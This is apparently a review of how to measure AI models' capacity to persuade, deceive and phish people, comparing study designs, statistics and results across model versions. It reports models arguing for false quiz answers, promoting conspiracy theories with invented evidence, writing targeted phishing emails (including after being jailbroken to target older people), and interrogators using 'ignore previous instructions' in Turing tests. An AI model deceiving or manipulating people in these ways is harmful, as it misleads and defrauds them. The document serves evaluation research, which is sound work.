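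Scores can drop below chance, and they then measure how well a model matches people's ideas of human writing, which may be wrong and may change, rather than how well readers can tell the texts apart. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a habit of answering "human" affects all texts alike, so it cannot push d′ below zero. A negative d′ requires machine texts to look more human than human ones do.

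Readers who guess may be overlooking evidence in the text. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They asked some people to pick the machine's answer and others to pick the human's. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.36 to 0.77 for people looking for the machine, and from 1.10 to 0.27 for people looking for the human. A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4.

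This is much better evidence of escalation than JudgeGPT's, since the task stayed the same and scores could still fall. But the two models appeared in separate series of experiments, so different readers could account for part of the change. GPT-4's answers were also conspicuously long, while GPT-5's were closer to human length, and readers relied heavily on length as a clue to GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 to be brief might have narrowed the gap.

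Readers still do better than chance on some kinds of text. Laubrock had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages on the same topics as messages by students, and cut them all to 25 words. For some of the messages, the models had seen examples of the students' style. People in a separate experiment rated the messages, and their ratings would still have ranked a machine message and a human one correctly about 82% of the time. A claim that people cannot recognise AI text therefore needs to specify the kind of text.

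### Longer conversations

A conversation gives people more evidence than a news fragment and lets them test their suspicions. In the three-party Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the person. A win rate of 50% is what guessing would produce, but the rate can rise to 100%, so the test can still measure improvement after interrogators can no longer identify the human.

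Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with university students and paid online participants, then 396 fifteen-minute games with online participants only. They gave some models a minimal prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were making an effort.

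| System | Prompt | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | its own script | 23% | 17% |

The fairest comparison between OpenAI models is GPT-4o against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt, because the same groups of people talked to both under the same rules. GPT-4.5's win rate was 14 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 25 points, assuming the games are independent), which is a real sign of improvement. But adding the persona to GPT-4.5 raised its win rate by far more, 37 points. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves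 how to do it. A tester who used only the minimal prompt would therefore badly underestimate how often GPT-4.5 can pass as human when someone prompts it well.

The drop from 73% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 does not show that the newer model was worse at passing for human. GPT-5's games were three times as long, and no students took part. GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its five-minute games against online participants alone. Llama 3.1, the same model in both tests, fell from 65% to 56% against online participants. Subtracting that fall leaves a gap of about 7 points between the two GPT models, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The win rate also varied with who took part. Llama with the persona won 65% of its five-minute games against online participants but only 45% against students, who could ask about campus life.

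Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. They were more accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. As people learn such tricks, the models' win rates could fall even if the models don't change.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue that short time limits may explain why models pass. They ran the test in person with no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, after about 14 minutes on average. Time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Interrogators in their study were not significantly more accurate in longer games, though those who found the choice hard may have talked for longer. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model than those that passed, and its prompt asked for formal language, nearly the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy teenager. Because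 the model, the prompt and the setting all differed, comparing the two studies cannot show how much difference a time limit makes.

A good start for a repeated test would be fifteen-minute games that use the same persona prompt each time, keep one model unchanged, and include a simple chatbot as a check. Win rates above 50% need careful interpretation. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the actual humans because it better fitted what they expected of a person, and Jones and Bergen note that people might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

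### Experienced readers

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to use better readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge English articles, half from American publications and half written by language models given the same titles. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, called 57% of GPT-4o's articles machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used the models for writing and editing had a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, for a d′ of about 3.2. None of them received training or feedback. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

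Experience with chatbots is not enough by itself to make people good at spotting a machine. Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users were no better at the Turing test, and Zhao and colleagues found that heavy use helped only with GPT-5's texts, and only when people were looking for the machine. Russell and colleagues' readers used the models specifically for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting, and they had whole articles to examine. They looked for overused words, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They were also specially selected. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader first, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds.

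A majority vote from such a panel detects AI text very well but measures change poorly. When OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, the vote's hit rate fell only from 100% to 97%, while the readers' average individual hit rate fell from 93% to 79%. Almost all of the drop in the average came from one reader, who had caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's, and none after the model was instructed to sound more human. The other four did as well as before. Individual scores therefore give earlier warning than the vote, but with five readers a single person can move the average by 14 points. A panel of 20 or 30 would be more reliable, and the tester would have to replace its members gradually and check that new readers match the others on old texts.

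Expert scores are also a limited measure of risk. They can show that a model has become harder to detect, but the typical fraud target is much more like the four inexperienced readers, for whom GPT-4o was already almost undetectable.

### RogueAI: spotting the liar

People can know they are talking to a machine and still be deceived by it. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to RogueGPT, tested whether people notice such deception. In its game, visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots, both running on GPT-4.1, about a fictional crime, such as the theft of bank passwords. One chatbot was instructed to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each one up to four questions before deciding which to shut down.

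Players picked the liar in 235 of 415 games (56.6%), slightly but significantly better than guessing. Those who used all eight questions did no better than the rest. Players who accused a chatbot outright were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who did not, perhaps because the accusers had already made up their minds.

The lying chatbot answered with questions three times as often as the truthful one, hedged in 30% of its replies compared with 17%, and gave slightly shorter answers. A simple classifier using these features identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Even a rule that always picked the chatbot with fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. Comparing the classifier with the players is a little unfair, since it learned from hundreds of games with known answers and most players had no practice. It also learned from only one model in three scenarios, and the clues may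 disappear with a different model or with a prompt that forbids answering a question with a question.

Running a classifier alongside human readers would make the ceiling less of a problem in any of these tests. Suppose players score 50%, no better than guessing, on two successive versions of a model, while a classifier retrained in the same way each time falls from 76% to 60%. The newer version's lies are harder to detect, although they fool no more players than before. Training people to look for the clues the classifier uses would therefore help less.

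## Measuring whether people change their minds

To measure whether people change their minds, which detection tests do not show, researchers run experiments similar to drug trials. They randomly assign people to a persuasive or neutral conversation and compare what the two groups think afterward.

### How a persuasion trial works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, run with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. About 16,000 of the 18,978 conversations were about British policy, and the rest were about donations to charity.

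In the policy experiments, each participant first rated a statement on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average served as the starting attitude. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that talked about a neutral subject. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuader argued for the statement by text for up to ten turns, which typically took about 14 minutes. The participant then rated the statement again on the same scales.

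Answers can drift even without persuasion, and the control group shows by how much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect with a regression, a method that splits an outcome into contributions from several sources. In words:

Attitude afterward = starting attitude + issue + group + earlier conversations + persuader + participant + chance

The starting attitude is included because someone who begins at 70 will probably finish higher than someone who begins at 30, whoever talks to them. The issue term accounts for some of the ten statements being easier to argue for than others. The group is the kind of persuader, and the persuasive effect is its contribution relative to the control group. The number of earlier conversations is included because many participants took part more than once. The last two named terms account for individuals who appear repeatedly, since 20 conversations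 held by one gifted debater are not 20 independent tests of debaters in general.

Suppose a participant moves from 40 to 56 after talking with an AI, while similar participants in the control group finish at 42. The effect is the 14-point difference between the final scores, not the participant's full 16-point change. The AI models in the first two studies had an average effect of 13.9 points.

### Human opponents as a yardstick

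An effect of 13.9 points is hard to judge by itself, so Hackenburg and colleagues had people attempt the same task. They recruited 132 laypeople without selecting for skill, and another 87 selected through a four-round online persuasion tournament. They also recruited 56 elite debaters who had competed at world championship level, and each debater practised on real participants for about an hour and a half before the study. In a second study, 43 debaters also used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. A third study used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received the topics a week in advance. The researchers offered the experts bonuses of £1,000 to encourage them to try hard.

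The AI persuaders across the studies were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6). On policy questions, all of them were prompted to persuade by providing information. They shifted attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than laypeople did, 4.6 more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than canvassers.

These comparisons make the scores easier to interpret. A model that beats professional canvassers is a strong persuader, even if it is hard to say what 13.9 points means. The gap between models and people should also change less than either score when the participants change. If next year's participants are more stubborn, for example, both models and people should persuade them less. Individual persuaders within a group differed little (their effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points), so replacing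 a few of them would barely change the group's average.

The figures above average over several models from four developers, so they don't show how one version compares with another. To compare two versions, it is more efficient to randomly split participants between them in the same round, and use the human group only to show what the scores mean. Measuring each version's lead over canvassers in separate rounds and then subtracting would combine the errors in both leads. The lead over canvassers had a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the difference between two such leads would have a margin of about 1.6 × √2 ≈ 2.3 points. If version A led by 5 points and version B by 6, the tester would learn almost nothing about which is more persuasive.

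The result for debaters illustrates the problem. Their overall deficit was 4.6 points, but it was 6.0 when the analysis compared the same debater conversations only with the AI conversations in their own study.

### Length, speed and the number of claims

The AI persuaders wrote far more than people did, and much faster, so in the second study Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI condition limited to human length and speed.

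| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI with human limits | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Because the limits changed both length and speed, the result does not show which one mattered. The chat program may also have made people slower than they would be elsewhere, since they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

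Holding length constant took some ingenuity, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its next target is (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words. The same method would help a tester whose newest model scores higher but also writes longer replies. If the lead disappears when the replies are equally long, the new version may not argue any better, although it would still be more persuasive in normal use.

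Length probably matters because longer messages hold more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the limits reduced this to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. There was no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders after controlling for the number of claims.

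This is a correlation across 13 averages, and it could have other causes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, provides somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned prompts at random and compared the number of claims each prompt produced with its persuasive effect. But a prompt that produces more claims may also change the conversation in other ways.

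### How long the effect lasts, and how often it occurs

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. In the policy studies, 2,782 people rated their statements again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, but people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

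The lasting effect helps answer the objection that participants in persuasion trials only say what they think the researchers want to hear. A neutral control conversation cannot rule this out, since it contains no argument to agree with. Participants are unlikely to still be answering out of politeness after ten months, though politeness could account for part of the original 12.9 points.

A follow-up this long has limited use for comparing versions. If the effects of two models differ by 3 points on the day and 15% of each effect remains ten months later, the difference by then is less than half a point. Detecting such a small difference would take far more participants than any of these trials had. A long follow-up is better for measuring what share of an immediate effect lasts, and that measurement does not need to be repeated for every new version.

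Testers also have to wait the same length of time before following up on each version. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a side experiment in which a chatbot that spoke well of social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). Three weeks later, 0.101 remained, or 60% of the effect, compared with about 15% after ten months in the policy trial. The topics and measures differ, so the two results do not form a single decay curve, but a tester who followed up one version after three weeks and the next after ten months could easily mistake the effect of the delay for a difference between models. Testers cannot yet predict which effects will last. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies almost never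 measure the psychological processes behind a change of mind, although these may affect how long the change lasts.

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation in the closing survey, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On one policy question recoded as a yes-or-no vote, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

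The covert chatbot had a smaller effect partly because 40% of the people who used it never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the program. But a few passing remarks also apparently persuade people much less than a sustained argument does. If those 40% were unaffected, the average effect on the others was about 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.06, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

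A survey trial measures what a model can do once it has someone's attention. This is a reasonable way to compare the abilities of two versions, but a poor way to predict how many minds either will change in public use. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. One reason may be that few real conversations are suited to persuasion.

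### When persuasion is deception

An attitude score does not distinguish honest persuasion from deception. A participant who moves 14 points toward a policy may have been persuaded by good evidence or by made-up statistics.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract each persuader's claims and check them against the web. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned more, as did people who heard more accurate claims.

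The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so this does not prove that a lie works as well as a fact in the same argument. It does show that testers cannot tell from a persuasion score when a new version starts making things up. The trial also cannot show that anyone ended up with a false belief, because a policy question has no correct answer. Testers need questions with known answers to show that.

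### Quizzes with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. During the quiz, a persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. A control group took the quiz alone. A second study repeated the test with DeepSeek v3.

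| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3 points) | 57.8% (−17.5 points) |

The loss of accuracy in the last column is the most direct measure of deception in any of these trials. Participants lost money by giving wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

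Raw changes in accuracy can mislead because they depend on how many questions people answer correctly without help. Someone who gets 70% right alone can gain at most 30 percentage points but lose up to 70. Claude's truthful arguments achieved 41% of the possible gain and its deceptive ones 22% of the possible loss, compared with 34% and 23% for DeepSeek. By this measure, truthful arguments had more effect than deceptive ones and the two models were about equally deceptive, whereas the raw changes suggested that lies worked better and that DeepSeek deceived people more than Claude did. The models are also hard to compare because the second study replaced forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing questions that people answer correctly about half the time, which leaves equal room for gains and losses.

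The length of the quiz also affects the results. People's acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points over ten questions, while their acceptance of its right answers did not fall significantly. A tester who shortened the quiz from one round to the next could make a new model look more deceptive.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people learn from such experience. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer.

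Some people would change their answers even without persuasion, especially if they had been guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance as (1 − c) / 2, where c is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a 40% chance for someone with a confidence of 0.2 and a 2.5% chance for someone with a confidence of 0.95. A success rate of 48% is therefore impressive only if participants were confident to begin with.

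In one of the harder tests by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 argued against answers that participants had got right and were, on average, 95% sure of. It had already argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations. It talked 48% of people out of the correct answer when they had received no feedback, and 21% when they had learned the correct answer after each conversation. Feedback during a session can therefore change a model's score, by an amount that depends on how often the model has already argued for wrong answers.

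Their experiments also help show when the truth has an advantage. In the first conversation, on questions people felt sure about, GPT-4.5 persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where people were unsure, it was equally persuasive either way. People who know little about a question presumably have little to check a false argument against. A new version of a model may therefore seem better at deceiving people if it is tested on more obscure questions than the old one was.

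### Conspiracy theories

People give up quiz answers easily because few care much about trivia. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested beliefs that people had chosen themselves. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

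The first three studies used three versions of GPT-4o: one with its safety training largely removed, the standard one, and one instructed to use only accurate arguments. The first two raised belief in a theory when arguing for it about as much as they lowered belief when arguing against it. The accuracy instruction cut the increase by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the reduction intact. In some conversations, the model started by defending the theory, then listed facts and ended up arguing against it.

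A fourth study compared models from four developers, all with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as instructed | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
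| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2's result shows a flaw in counting refusals as zero effect. The model openly refused only 16% of the time, but in 62% of conversations it argued against the theory, and people believed the theory less afterward. A tester should record that as a negative effect. The Gemini figure mixes two versions because Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro behind the same access point during the study.

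Claude had the largest effect, though its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. A model can mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the first two studies, even the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by about 11 points. A fact-checker going sentence by sentence would have found little to object to, so the accuracy of a model's claims is not enough to measure how deceptive it is.

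These studies had no neutral conversation for comparison, which weakens the finding that truth has no advantage. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when arguing against. If just discussing a conspiracy theory for ten minutes made people 3 points more sceptical, Claude's real effects would be 26.2 and 14.1 points. The total distance between the two groups, about 40 points, would not change, and neither would comparisons between models arguing in the same direction.

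People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant.

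### What to record

A test of deceptive potential should have each model version argue for both true and false statements, assigned at random, and include a neutral conversation for comparison. The invented scores below show why a single average is not enough.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward true statements | 10 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| Shift toward false statements | 10 points | 10 points | 14 points |
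| Average persuasive effect | 10 points | 12 points | 12 points |

B and C look equally improved on the average, but only C has become better at deceiving people. The tester should also record how confident participants were at the start and report results separately for those who were sure and those who were unsure, since the advantage of the truth seems to depend on initial confidence.

For each conversation, the tester should save the number of factual claims and the share that are accurate. The scoring rule has to stay the same. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, 2025) counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, while Costello and colleagues counted one as false if it scored below 40, so their percentages are not comparable. Hackenburg's study also excludes conversations without checkable claims from its accuracy figures, and a tester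 who does the same should report how many there were. If the automated fact-checker changes, the tester should use the new one to rescore the old conversations.

Persistence is the hardest of these to measure for false beliefs, because researchers should not leave people misinformed for ten months. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims in a second conversation immediately afterward, and participants typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This protected the participants but made it impossible to learn how long the false belief would have lasted. Testers can instead follow up with people who heard accurate arguments, using the same interval for every version, and use the share of the effect that remains as a rough guide to how long the effects of deception would last. It is unknown whether false beliefs fade at the same rate.

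## Measuring whether people act

A fraudster profits only when someone clicks, pays or gives something away. Ratings and quizzes don't measure whether people do these things. A reader may find an email convincing and ignore it, or distrust it and click out of curiosity. Recording what people do therefore measures the potential for harm more directly.

Measuring whether people act is also harder to do ethically. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers cannot defend causing real harm in an experiment. Their participants could donate part of a bonus to an invented charity or invest it in an invented fund. Afterward, they watched a debriefing video and took a compulsory quiz on it. People who expect a fake email will look out for it, so researchers who run trials of phishing (fraudulent messages that try to get people to click a link or reveal information) usually hide the purpose until the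 end. This deception can also affect the rest of the participants' organisation. The company that hosted the trial in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) cancelled one simulated email, which imitated a fraud in a chief executive's name, because it confused staff.

Most trials record only whether people click a link, which does no damage if the link leads to the researchers' own page. But many people who click would never go on to enter a password or send money. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes one of the few trials that went further, recording whether any of 2,624 students submitted their login details.

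### The 2024 phishing trial

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target, on 101 people recruited around university campuses. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email, and explained the deception afterward. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

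| Kind of email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam mail | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

In the automated group, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. Heiding and colleagues concluded that the system performed as well as human experts. But with groups this small, the difference between the two has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so either could be much better.

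The expert group was also an imperfect baseline. The experts wrote a single email for all 24 people, whereas the AI wrote a different one for each person. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake made the link cover far more text than intended. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the correct version. That gap could be due to chance, but if the mistake attracted clicks, the experts' click rate without it would be closer to 38% than 54%.

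The advantage over ordinary scam mail is too large to be chance, but the writing may not explain all of it, because the scam email advertised a $320 workshop while the expert email offered a research position. Also, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Someone who never opened the email counts as having resisted it, so all four click rates are probably lower than they would be among people who read the emails.

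### Had the models improved in a year?

Heiding and colleagues describe their result as a significant improvement on the previous year, when models needed human help to match experts. They compare it mainly with an earlier trial by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*.

| | 2023 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 112, mostly with addresses at one university | 101, recruited around university campuses |
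| AI system | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o researching each person |
| AI emails | One gift-card offer for the whole group | A different email for each person |
| Expert email | A gift-card offer | A research position |
| Second mailing | After three days, to anyone who had not clicked | None described |
| Clicks on AI emails | 30–44% | 54% |
| Clicks on AI emails with human help | 43–81% | 56% |
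| Clicks on expert emails | 69–79% | 54% |

The lower figure in each 2023 range appears to include everyone, while the higher one appears to leave out people who never responded. The 2024 rates include everyone, so they should be compared with the lower figures. By that comparison, the AI's click rate rose by 24 points and the experts' fell by 15. The experts' decline accounts for more than a third of the change in the gap between them, and human experts are unlikely to have lost that much skill in a year. The different offer and the lack of a second mailing are more plausible reasons, and such changes could have affected the AI's score too.

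Participants in the 2023 trial had been promised a gift card for taking part. The fake emails also offered them a gift card, and had a footer identifying them as part of a research study. Some participants may have clicked because they thought they were collecting their reward.

Heiding and colleagues also graded the AI emails. They would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% in 2023. But every 2023 percentage is a multiple of 25, which suggests that those grades cover only four emails. The researchers used a straight-line projection to predict that models would soon outperform experts, but so little data is weak support for that prediction.

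The 2024 system was probably better than the 2023 one, if only because it could research its targets. The two trials cannot show how much better it was, or how much of the improvement came from the language model rather than the search tool. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test both systems in the same trial, using emails with the same offer.

### Trials with newer models

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test on 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to join a study about emails. Each received one to three AI-written phishing messages. Twelve people (11%) clicked and immediately saw a page explaining the study.

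Meta's models drew 8 clicks from 91 emails, xAI's Grok drew 3 from 83, and Claude drew 1 from 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 drew none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. Even with no clicks in 33 emails, GPT's true rate could be around 10%, above the 9% observed for Meta. The results also don't identify the model versions, and the emails came from several templates. The click rate fell from 54% in 2024 to 11%, but the recipients and emails were so different that this doesn't show models became worse at phishing.

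The choice of email alone can greatly change the click rate. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent each of three phishing emails to 450 students, and the click rates were 45%, 78% and 42%. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes an experiment with 7,225 students in which one pretext had a click rate of 37.3%, while the average across all eight conditions was 13.3%. If a tester changed the pretext between model versions, that could easily affect the click rate more than the change of model did.

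Larger trials are possible. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared model-written and human-written emails sent to roughly 9,000 university employees. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues that measured clicks on AI-written emails among about 7,700 recipients. If a trial of that size split its recipients equally between two versions and about 10% clicked, the margin of error on the difference would be only 1.3 percentage points. But large trials inside an organisation usually send fake emails to people who have not agreed to receive them, so they need strong ethical oversight.

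No phishing trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the same protocol to test successive versions of a model. The closest equivalent comes from tests of manipulation in conversation. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than a control without generative AI but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models". The full study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the method behind that assessment but covers only Gemini 3 Pro.

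### Asking people what they would do

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) avoided live deception. Twenty-five people gave details about their work, hobbies and possessions, then received 12 text messages written for them, some by GPT-4 and some by students with little experience and limited time. The participants ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would intend to click.

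Participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could be due to chance. The topic had a clearer effect. Participants were more likely to say they would click on messages about someone's job than on those about hobbies or social media posts. As in many of the detection tests, they were no better than chance at telling whether GPT-4 or a student had written a message.

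This design suits repeated testing because the same person compares every source. A tester could have two model versions write messages for the same consenting participants. But participants know they are judging possible scams, and someone who would click on a delivery notice while rushing to a meeting may reject it when asked to study it. For this reason, Francia and colleagues do not treat their percentages as estimates of real click rates.

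Suspicion ratings have the same limitation. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers were less suspicious of AI-written emails they found more personalised (a correlation of −0.49). This may help explain why some emails work, but testers would still need field data to know how many more clicks a given drop in suspicion produces.

### Real money for a real charity

The researchers who ran the policy trials against human persuaders also ran a donation study with 2,888 people. Participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

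| Comparison | Difference in the share of the bonus donated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against neutral conversation | +21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against neutral conversation | +6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7 points | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One percentage point here is one penny, so the AI raised about 15p more per person than the canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI increased both the share of people who gave anything (by 6.0 points) and the average gift among donors (by 12.9 points). About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new decision. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect by then.

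The measure is practical for comparing versions because it has a clear unit, costs at most £1 per person, and leaves no one worse off than when they arrived. But this study tested only one model, and a decision about £1 may not predict decisions about larger sums.

Donations to Save the Children also measure influence rather than deception. The charity exists and received the money, and a participant who donated after hearing accurate facts had not been misled. Using an invented charity, as Akbulut and colleagues did, would not solve this problem, because the false belief that the charity exists would come from the researchers, and people in the control group would hold it too.

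In a test of deception, the model itself must say something false that affects the participant's decision. For example, it could recommend the worse of two investments when the participant's own information shows that the other pays more. Researchers would record how much people staked on the worse option, compare this with a control group, and refund all losses. A larger difference between the groups with a newer version would show that it was better at getting people to act against their own interests.

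### When attitudes and actions come apart

Action tests are slower and more expensive than attitude tests, so it would help if attitudes predicted actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models talked with each participant about one of eight real petitions, for about seven minutes on average, without revealing that they were trying to persuade. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address, and only completed signatures counted.

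Persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

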